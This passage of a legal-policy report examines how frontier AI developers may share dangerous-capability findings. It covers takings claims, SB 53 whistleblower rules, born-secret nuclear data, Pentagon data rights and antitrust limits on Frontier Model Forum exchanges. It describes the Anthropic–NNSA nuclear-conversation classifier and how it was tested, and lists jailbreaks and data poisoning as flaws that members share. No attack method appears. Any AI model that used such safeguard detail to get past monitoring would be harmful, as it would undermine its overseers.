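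The Court first held that the data was property to the extent that state law protected it as a trade secret. It then asked whether the government had gone far enough to "take" it. Courts weigh several factors here, but the justices found one decisive: whether Monsanto had invested in the data with a reasonable expectation that the agency would keep it secret. Congress had rewritten the pesticide statute twice, so the U.S. Supreme Court reached different answers for three periods:

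- Before 22 October 1972, the statute did not mention confidentiality. The Court did not count the Trade Secrets Act as a guarantee to companies. Without an express promise, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, and there was no taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, Congress promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Using or disclosing the data contrary to that promise could be a taking.
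- From 1 October 1978, the statute told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell, had no good claim.

Even a company with a good claim usually gets money rather than an order stopping the disclosure, because the Constitution permits takings if the government pays for them. The Court left Monsanto to seek compensation afterwards. Compensation is a poor remedy for an AI developer, because money would not restore the secrecy and a court would struggle to value a six-week lead over a rival.

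In the sample report, the detailed test results and the computing figures are the most likely secrets. A takings claim over them would depend on what California had promised. If the developer included some of the results in an internal-risk summary, it could cite the need-to-know rule as an express promise. If the state then published the summary, the case would resemble the middle period in *Monsanto*, and the developer would have a strong claim. For an incident report, developers have notice from the statute that the state may send it to federal agencies, so a company would probably lose if it called that transfer a taking. The state would find it harder to defend publishing the report, but an exemption from records requests is not quite a promise never to publish.

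The developer could also argue that advance warning alone does not defeat its claim. In the last period, Monsanto received permission to sell a dangerous chemical in return for its data, whereas California does not license AI models. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court stressed the benefit Monsanto had received and held that being allowed to sell raisins was not comparable. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston struck down, as an unconstitutional taking, a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies reveal each brand's ingredients, which could then be published. The state's best reply would be that a model able to attack a waterworks is dangerous in the way a pesticide is, unlike raisins. Nobody has tested these arguments for AI capabilities.

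SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by allowing redactions. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls these provisions a "safety valve" that can reduce takings claims, but concedes that they may undercut transparency. A law that required developers to publish complete capability reports would be much more exposed to such claims.

### xAI's challenge to training-data disclosure

Another California law, AB 2013, has already produced such a case. Since January 2026 it has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The law lists twelve topics for the summary and has no redaction clause like SB 53's. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block enforcement, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague.

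The court refused on 4 March 2026. It found that xAI was unlikely to win its takings claim as filed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which also did not help xAI.

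The ruling therefore leaves the property question largely open. A developer that could name particular secrets, perhaps in a sealed filing, might have a stronger case. AB 2013 also covers systems released as early as 2022, and a developer whose model predated the law might have a stronger case too. Under *Monsanto*, a company that built its datasets before California gave any warning has a better claim to have expected secrecy.

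xAI came closer on free speech, in PPC Land's reading. It argued that the law dictates what companies must say, so California should have to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The court instead treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a state to satisfy. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which favours more transparency, filed a brief there on 22 July, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year.

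Ninth Circuit precedent poses a small legal risk to SB 53. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports for officials on how their services might harm children. The law made companies give opinions on a contested subject, and keeping the reports confidential did not solve that problem. SB 53's risk assessments also involve judgement. A court might see predictions about a model's ability to attack a power station as ordinary product safety information, which seems the better view, but a requirement to disclose only test results would be easier to defend than one to give an opinion on how dangerous the model is.

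### The employee who reports a danger

If a company decides not to disclose a danger, a tester who thinks this is reckless may still be able to report it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a danger, or using a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

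An employee who sues needs to show only that reporting contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employee reports, like incident reports, are exempt from public records requests, and the state may pass on both.

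The main limit is that the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics attacked late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A safety tester should qualify, but a sales engineer who saw the same results probably would not, nor would an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of law, but it is little help if the company has found a serious danger and broken no law. New York's final Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

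Federal law offers some protection if the company sues the tester for revealing its secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, a person is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in a court filing made under seal. It applies to any individual, including a contractor, regardless of who owns the secret, so it could cover the utility's configuration file as well as the developer's results.

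The immunity does not cover other claims, such as one for breaking into a computer system to get the documents, and it does not stop a company from dismissing an employee. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement can still sue that employee under the federal trade secrets statute, but cannot recover punitive-style damages or legal fees.

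SB 53 lets a covered tester report a capability that is dangerous but lawful, whereas the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law. A covered tester who reported such a capability to the attorney general would probably be safe even without the immunity, because suing over the report would look like retaliation, and the company would struggle to prove a breach of a secrecy duty that California forbids it to enforce. A contractor could make neither argument under SB 53. Neither statute protects someone who takes the results to a journalist, a rival developer or a foreign government.

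Even a qualifying tester takes a risk by copying too much. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the federal immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it could not yet tell what all the documents contained or whether he would use them only to report wrongdoing.

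## Nuclear and military agencies and findings that become classified

A developer cannot easily tell on its own whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Most of the correct answers are classified, so its testers may be unable to distinguish a useful answer from a plausible mistake. The people who can are in the nuclear weapons laboratories, the military and the intelligence services. A developer can share information with them much as it would with CAISI, but they may not be allowed to tell the developer what they learn.

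### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

The best-documented example involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the red-teaming was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

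Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. They announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and the staff used it to build the classifier.

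Testing was harder, because the NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, the NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic made changes and tried again.

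The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Nearly three quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, so if the total was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could be 3% or 4%. Most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear physics are presumably students, engineers or curious readers, so a rate that low could still produce more false alarms than correct ones.

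Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers made their prompts deliberately alarming, and a spy would word prompts more carefully.

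Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards in partnership with the NNSA. Each developer would therefore still need its own arrangement with the agency. Under this approach, Anthropic and the NNSA avoid the secrecy problem by exchanging only artificial prompts and a list that Anthropic was allowed to see. That is enough to test a filter, but a capability report has to contain the real finding.

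### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI chairs a wider group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which dates from November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its other founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency;
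- the National Institutes of Health.

The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-team exercises. The topics include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

A result that a developer gives CAISI could therefore reach the NSA or a weapons laboratory, if the Trade Secrets Act and any agreement with the developer allow the transfer. Experts there may know which power stations use the vulnerable software, or how a foreign military would exploit it. If they add that knowledge, the combined finding may be classified even though the developer's report contained no government secrets.

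### Nuclear information that may be secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

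Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Act's definition of Restricted Data requires no such decision and makes no exception for private work. The Energy Department therefore maintains that private people can create Restricted Data without government money or access to classified documents, and that the data is secret from the moment it exists. This view is usually called "born secret".

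Courts have hardly tested the idea. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

The born-secret view has some merit, because a working bomb design is equally dangerous whether it comes from a hobbyist or a government laboratory. But people cannot obey a secrecy rule if they cannot know what is secret, and US free speech law rarely allows the government to ban publication in advance. A court today might well reject the view in a case about a journalist, but an AI company's lawyers would still not want to test it in court.

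A developer could easily trigger the rule by accident. If a tester asks a model to design a bomb component and the answer is correct, then on the born-secret view the transcript is Restricted Data, even though the tester cannot know this and the company has no approval to store it. If the model gives the same answer whenever anyone asks, the government might argue that its weights also contain Restricted Data. No court has considered that argument, but it would make copying or releasing the weights risky.

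The Act also requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in atomic weapons to report it to the Energy Department within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application. It is unclear whether getting a design from a chatbot counts as making an invention or discovery.

For most people, disclosing Restricted Data is a crime only if they intend to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe the data will be used that way. A warning given in good faith to an American rival would probably not meet that test. The Act is stricter with current and former government contractors and their employees, who commit an offence if they knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, whatever their motive. The penalty is only a fine, but a developer that becomes an NNSA contractor to have its model checked may expose its staff to more liability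 than if it had not become one.

### Classified test results and cleared staff

The sample report is about industrial control software, so it falls under the ordinary classification rules in Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009. An official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security, and the information must concern a subject listed in the order. The listed subjects include weaknesses in infrastructure and scientific or technological matters related to national security, so a government laboratory's results on attacking a power station could easily qualify.

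Under the 2026 order on frontier models, the process for measuring cyber capabilities is classified, so some secrecy is certain. The White House told agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold, but not where the threshold was or which ability had crossed it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. These assessors would probably catch some errors, but the developer wouldn't learn much more, because they would have to keep the same secrets.

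To receive a classified result, an employee needs a security clearance, a need to know the information and an approved place to read it. The company also needs a facility clearance. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Energy Department has its own clearances for Restricted Data. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, which rules out many researchers at AI companies. A few employees at a developer could therefore know why a model is dangerous but not be allowed to explain it to the engineers who would have to fix it.

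Developers may also know little about how the military uses their models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic supplies special versions of Claude to national security agencies but cannot see the Defense Department's prompts. Those versions record a risk score for each prompt, but the company cannot see the scores either. If a military user discovered a new dangerous ability, Anthropic would not know unless someone told it.

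### Warning a rival after classification

Suppose the developer in the sample case sends its report to CAISI, and a national laboratory repeats the tests. The laboratory finds that the model can also disable a safety system used in hundreds of factories, and an official classifies that result. The developer wants to warn a rival whose next model will probably be just as capable.

The classification rules probably still allow the developer to send its original report to the rival. The developer produced the report with its own money before the government was involved, and giving an agency a copy does not normally give the government ownership or control of the original. The government's security rules for contractors have likewise long held that information a company develops privately can be classified only if it includes classified information the company had received, or if the government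 first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Officials could ask the developer to say nothing, and it might agree, but a request does not make the report classified.

The developer is not allowed to pass on the laboratory's result. A cleared employee who revealed it to the rival could face prosecution, even if the rival badly needed to know. The agency would have to send the warning itself, either to cleared staff at the rival or in a version without the classified parts. The NNSA prepared its list of nuclear indicators with this sort of sharing in mind, so agencies can share this way when they are willing.

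It is harder to keep the developer's own information separate from the classified findings. If a cleared employee edits the original report to say that safety systems deserve special attention, the edit may reveal the secret. If the developer's engineers later find the same weakness independently, the developer may struggle to prove that they did. It should therefore keep a dated copy of the report from before it contacted the government, and have staff who never saw the classified result write any warning to rivals. Before handing anything over, it should also try to get the agency to promise a shareable version by a fixed date.

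If the government had paid for the developer's tests, it could probably classify those results too, because the developer would have produced them for the government. If the finding concerned nuclear weapon design, the original report might already be Restricted Data, and the developer might have had no right to warn the rival even before contacting an agency.

### What the Pentagon may do with a contractor's data

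The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, usually acquires a licence to use what a contractor delivers, while the contractor keeps ownership. The scope of the licence depends mainly on who paid for the development. Under the department's standard contract terms, the main categories are:

| What the contractor delivers | The department's rights | What they allow |
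|---|---|---|
| Data or software developed entirely with government money | Unlimited rights | Using it for any purpose and giving it to anyone |
| Data or software developed with both sides' money | Government purpose rights | Sharing it for government work, including with the contractor's competitors; normally unlimited after five years |
| Technical data developed entirely at private expense | Limited rights | Use within the government, with narrow exceptions such as emergency repairs |
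| Non-commercial software developed entirely at private expense | Restricted rights | Running and backing up the software, with strict limits on copying and sharing |
| Commercial software | The usual commercial licence | Whatever the licence permits, if it is consistent with federal law |

A model that a developer already sells would normally count as commercial software, so the department would get little right to share its weights. But if a non-commercial contract specifies testing as part of the work, the department gets unlimited rights in the resulting test data, even if the developer built the model with its own money. The department could then give the data to a rival. Public safety might require that, but the developer should know about the possibility before it signs.

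A contractor has to mark data that it wants to restrict, because the department presumes that it has unlimited rights in unmarked technical data. A contractor that omits a marking has only a limited time to add it. Companies can avoid many of these rules by signing an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement for research and prototypes in which the two sides negotiate data rights themselves.

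A developer that shares its report without a contract grants the department no such licence, but it also has no contractual promise to enforce, so it must rely mostly on exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. If it submits the report in a marked, unsolicited proposal, procurement rules have traditionally barred officials from using the contents in negotiations with another firm without the developer's agreement.

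A company may also be able to claim damages after a leak. In Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA (2005), the D.C. Circuit allowed a drug maker to sue the government for misappropriation after the Food and Drug Administration allegedly put the company's trade secrets on a public website. But in a dispute over classified work, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court and sometimes ends the case. For that reason, even a short nondisclosure agreement is better than relying on a lawsuit.

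### Limits on using Americans' personal data

One of the sample report's transcripts contains a utility's configuration file that includes employees' names. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and some organisations) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved.

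The Defense Department's 2016 manual of these procedures treats information as collected once one of the department's intelligence agencies receives it, even if somebody volunteered it. The agency must have an authorised purpose for collecting it, and generally has up to five years to decide whether it may permanently keep information about a US person who is in the country. The employees' names would probably have no intelligence value, so the agency should eventually delete them, but it would be much safer for the developer to remove them before sending the report.

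The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies disclose records about citizens and permanent residents. Its main protections cover records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. If the NSA filed the transcript under the model's name, those protections might not apply to the employees in it.

The 1981 order also forbids agencies from asking a company to do what they may not do themselves. If officials direct or encourage a private company's searches, courts can treat the company as an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would then apply. The nuclear classifier is closer to a government search than an ordinary spam filter is, because a federal agency helped design it. Anthropic's legal risk is still fairly low if it runs the classifier for its own safety reasons and decides for itself what to report.

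These rules mostly govern what agencies may collect, keep and pass on. They are less useful against the risk that AI will find revealing patterns in data an agency already holds lawfully. In contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that lawmakers did not have AI-assisted surveillance in mind when they wrote existing law. It refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

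### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. An agency spokesperson said in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic could keep running the classifier it had already built, but would have difficulty updating the indicators or checking new versions without the NNSA's experts.

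Information still reached the government by other routes. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making its Mythos model available outside the company in April, and later gave government partners access to it.

The courts have reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under another procurement law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

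The stop-work orders show the risk to any developer that depends on a voluntary partnership, though neither case is about who may receive a capability report. An agency can withdraw its help within days because of an unrelated dispute, while the company's cleared employees must still keep the secrets they learned from the agency.

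## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and competition law

A developer that wants to warn its rivals can do so through an existing channel if it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the Forum's six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum had spent the previous year settling its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information:

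- flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the material from which a model learns);
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, including details of likely attackers and their methods;
- "capabilities of concern", abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a pathogen or carrying out cyberattacks.

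The sample report belongs in the last category. The flaws it lists are in industrial control software, not an AI model, so a member would presumably share them only as evidence of what its model can do.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published the nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive: detecting threats, developing models safely, responding to incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. The loosest purpose is safe development, which lets a member generate artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. Training a model on examples of attacks can teach it to refuse such requests, but could also teach it how to attack.

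The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members shared information in the first year, including vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. It says the Forum used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. It gives no example of a member warning the others that an unreleased model had become dangerous, although the agreement allows such warnings.

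Felstead found very few public details of how the Forum's members share information. Outsiders don't know how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them, whether each warning goes to all six companies, or what happens to a member that misuses one. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but outsiders can't verify this.

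The published limits make legal sense. None of the three categories includes prices, costs, customers or launch plans, the subjects that worry antitrust lawyers most. The list of permitted uses helps protect trade secrets, because a member that used a rival's test results to build a better hacking tool would probably breach a duty of confidence. The breach would be hard to detect, though, because an engineer cannot forget having read that an attack works. Limiting the agreement to six known companies also helps each of them show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Because the published terms do not commit members to act on what they learn, sharing a finding does not amount to agreeing to delay a release.

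### When exchanging information breaks US law

Rivals can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In United States v. Container Corporation (1969), makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States asked one another what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. Each was free to refuse but usually answered, expecting the same favour in return. The 18 companies supplied about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the region. The companies' boxes were much alike, and buyers chose mainly on price. The Supreme Court held that the exchange was itself joint action and was illegal because it tended to keep prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have.

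*Container* left many lawyers unsure whether every exchange of prices was illegal per se. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said that such exchanges are not, because they can make a market more efficient. It told judges to look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and to be most suspicious of exchanges of current prices. The defendants, makers of plasterboard, had phoned competitors to check whether a customer really had a lower offer. They argued that they made the calls to comply with another statute, which restricts price discrimination but lets a seller match a rival's offer, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse. A developer therefore can't assume that a good reason for calling a rival exempts the call from antitrust law.

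Todd v. Exxon (2001) explains most clearly how courts analyse an exchange. An Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil companies had held down pay by sharing detailed salary data. The federal appeals court in New York, in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, distinguished two ways in which such data can matter. A plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement to fix salaries, which would be illegal per se. Or the plaintiff can attack the exchange itself under the rule of reason, by showing that it harmed competition even without such an agreement. The employee took the latter course, and the court let the case proceed. It considered several features of the exchange:

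- **Age.** Current data, and especially plans for the future, are more dangerous than old data.
- **Detail.** Figures about identifiable companies or jobs are more dangerous than broad averages.
- **Access.** Data that only the participants can see is more suspicious than data that customers or workers can see too.
- **The market.** Coordination is easier where a few companies sell similar things to buyers who have little choice.

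The oil companies were sued even though they had used a consultant to collect and process the data. The Forum's role as intermediary would not by itself protect its members either.

Safety is also a weaker defence than it may seem. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason concerns effects on competition and does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason to doubt that agencies may weigh safety against harm to competition.

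A developer would do better to argue that sharing test results improves its products. Customers want models that criminals can't easily use against them, and companies compete on product quality. This argument works for most warnings, but it works badly for an agreement to stop selling a product.

### What to remove from the sample report

These cases suggest different treatment for different parts of the sample report:

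| Part of the report | Antitrust risk in sending it to a rival | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Low, though they do say something about a future product | Results by type of attack, without comparisons to competitors' models |
| Safeguards | Low for how they work; higher for how strict they will be at launch | Technical description only |
| Model identifier | Moderate, because it reveals an unreleased product | A code that means nothing outside the company |
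| Compute used | Moderate to high, because it helps a rival estimate costs and capacity | Leave out |
| Planned release date | High | Leave out |
| Example transcripts | Low, except that one identifies a customer | Remove the utility's name |

The test results are current and detailed, and only rivals will see them. Under *Todd*, all three features count against an exchange of information. But the results aren't prices or sales plans. A competitor could use the success rate of an attack on a simulated pumping station to test its own model, though it is hard to see how it could use that rate to charge its customers more.

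The market's structure is less reassuring. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that concentration "does not seem to be a problem" in AI, pointing to at least five frontier developers. Five is far fewer than the 18 box makers in *Container*. But AI models differ much more than cardboard boxes, and Baasch noted that developers overtake one another on some benchmark every week. Both make it harder for rivals to coordinate. If the developer sent only the results, a court would probably find nothing wrong.

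The release date is different because it is a future plan that customers don't yet know. A rival that knew the launch was six weeks away could keep its prices up until then, or postpone its own model. The rival needs to know that the warning is urgent, but "expect this ability to be public within two months" is still an approximate release date. The developer could give the date to the government, or announce it publicly so that customers and competitors learn it at the same time.

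Even an edited report may let a rival guess that a launch is near, because developers often test for dangerous abilities shortly before release. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model can similarly let a competitor infer sensitive information. The usual precaution is to send the report only to the rival's safety staff and bar them from passing it to anyone who sets prices or plans products. Small companies may find this impossible, because the same few people do all these jobs.

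The National Cooperative Research and Production Act might give the companies some further protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to research ventures that qualify under the Act, and companies that notify the government of a venture can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead explains that the Act covers the exchange of research information but excludes information about costs, prices, sales, marketing or distribution that the venture does not reasonably need. It also protects only people making or carrying out a contract, so it might cover Forum members, who have signed an agreement, but not an engineer who phones a friend at another company.

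### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. It can apply to American companies when their conduct affects competition in Europe. British law has a very similar rule.

Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission regards some information exchanges as restrictions "by object", meaning that they are harmful enough by nature that it need not prove any effect on the market. Examples include exchanging future prices, production capacity, or future product characteristics that matter to consumers. Sharing the launch date of a model with new abilities could easily fall into this group. For most other exchanges, the Commission looks at effects and considers much the same features as American courts do.

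European law is stricter than US law, under which a company doesn't join an agreement just by opening an email. Under the EU courts' case law, a single exchange can be enough for an infringement, and a company that receives a competitor's plans and stays in the market is presumed to have taken them into account. It can avoid this presumption by objecting clearly or reporting the contact to the authorities. A rival's European lawyers might therefore want to return the unedited sample report immediately, which would undermine its purpose as a safety warning.

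The companies can still defend a restrictive exchange under Article 101(3). They must prove that it produces real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that it doesn't eliminate competition. A developer could probably prove this for test results that help rivals block an attack, but would struggle to prove that sharing the release date was necessary.

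A case about diesel cars shows how technical talks between competitors can break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total; Daimler had reported the cartel and paid nothing. The companies had met to discuss systems for cleaning exhaust gas. They agreed on tank sizes for the cleaning fluid and removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. They had not fixed prices. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

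When AI developers share the safeguards section of a capability report, telling rivals how to block an attack resembles designing a common filler neck. If the companies also tell each other that none of them plans to do more than the legal minimum, what they are doing is much closer to what the carmakers did.

### The guidance that US agencies withdrew

US companies used to have more official advice on these questions. Health care policy statements that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in the 1990s included a "safety zone" for exchanges of prices and wages, which lawyers in other industries also relied on. To qualify, a third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine at least five companies' data, with none contributing more than a quarter. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the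 FTC followed in July. Justice Department officials argued that modern software could make even old, aggregated data useful for coordination.

In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complains that the agencies did this in the last weeks of the Biden administration without planning a replacement.

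Neither withdrawal changed the Sherman Act or the court decisions, and together they removed little protection for capability reports. A report about one company's current model could never have met the conditions of the safety zone for old, combined data. The general safety zone in the 2000 guidelines covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, a share the Forum's members together would surely have exceeded. Developers mainly lost an explanation of how officials would assess an exchange outside the safety zones and which precautions would count in its favour.

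On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should cover, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). Several organisations asked for a section on AI safety. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reported in August that they had issued nothing on AI security. In November most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but said that guidance would help. No replacement guidance seems to have appeared yet.

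A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Just Security objects that such letters often take months, too slow for an urgent warning. The delay is a good reason not to request one for each capability report, but it matters much less for a standing agreement like the Forum's, which took a year to negotiate and has been in force for well over a year. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, but it would give the members' lawyers something to rely on. The Forum's public accounts of its agreement do not mention such a letter.

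### How much antitrust fear explains

The best-known evidence that antitrust law holds companies back comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Meserole was discussing distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many developers do this legitimately, but American companies complain that Chinese competitors do it to their models on a huge scale and against their terms of service. Meserole explained that members had to be fairly conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, and said of stopping it, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

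Two months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. This is consistent with the testimony. The companies were exchanging information about detection but avoiding discussion of a joint response.

Competition law gives the Forum's members a reason to share information without agreeing on how to respond to it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a company that told a rival what a suspicious account looks like, because that is an exchange of information. An agreement that all of them will refuse the same customers could look like a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn per se. An agreement to limit access to their models could look like a restriction of output. Discussing these options isn't illegal, but a plaintiff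 who later alleged a conspiracy would start by requesting the minutes. The lawyers' caution is therefore understandable, though the law doesn't require companies to avoid the discussion altogether.

Meserole's evidence is first-hand, but the Forum depends on the companies for its funding. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) said he did not intend to advocate particular policies, but asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law let companies share. Just Security makes the stronger claim that antitrust fear is a central reason why developers don't collaborate more on security. It reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are the obstacle. Its authors, who helped develop a bill to change the law, acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also be to blame.

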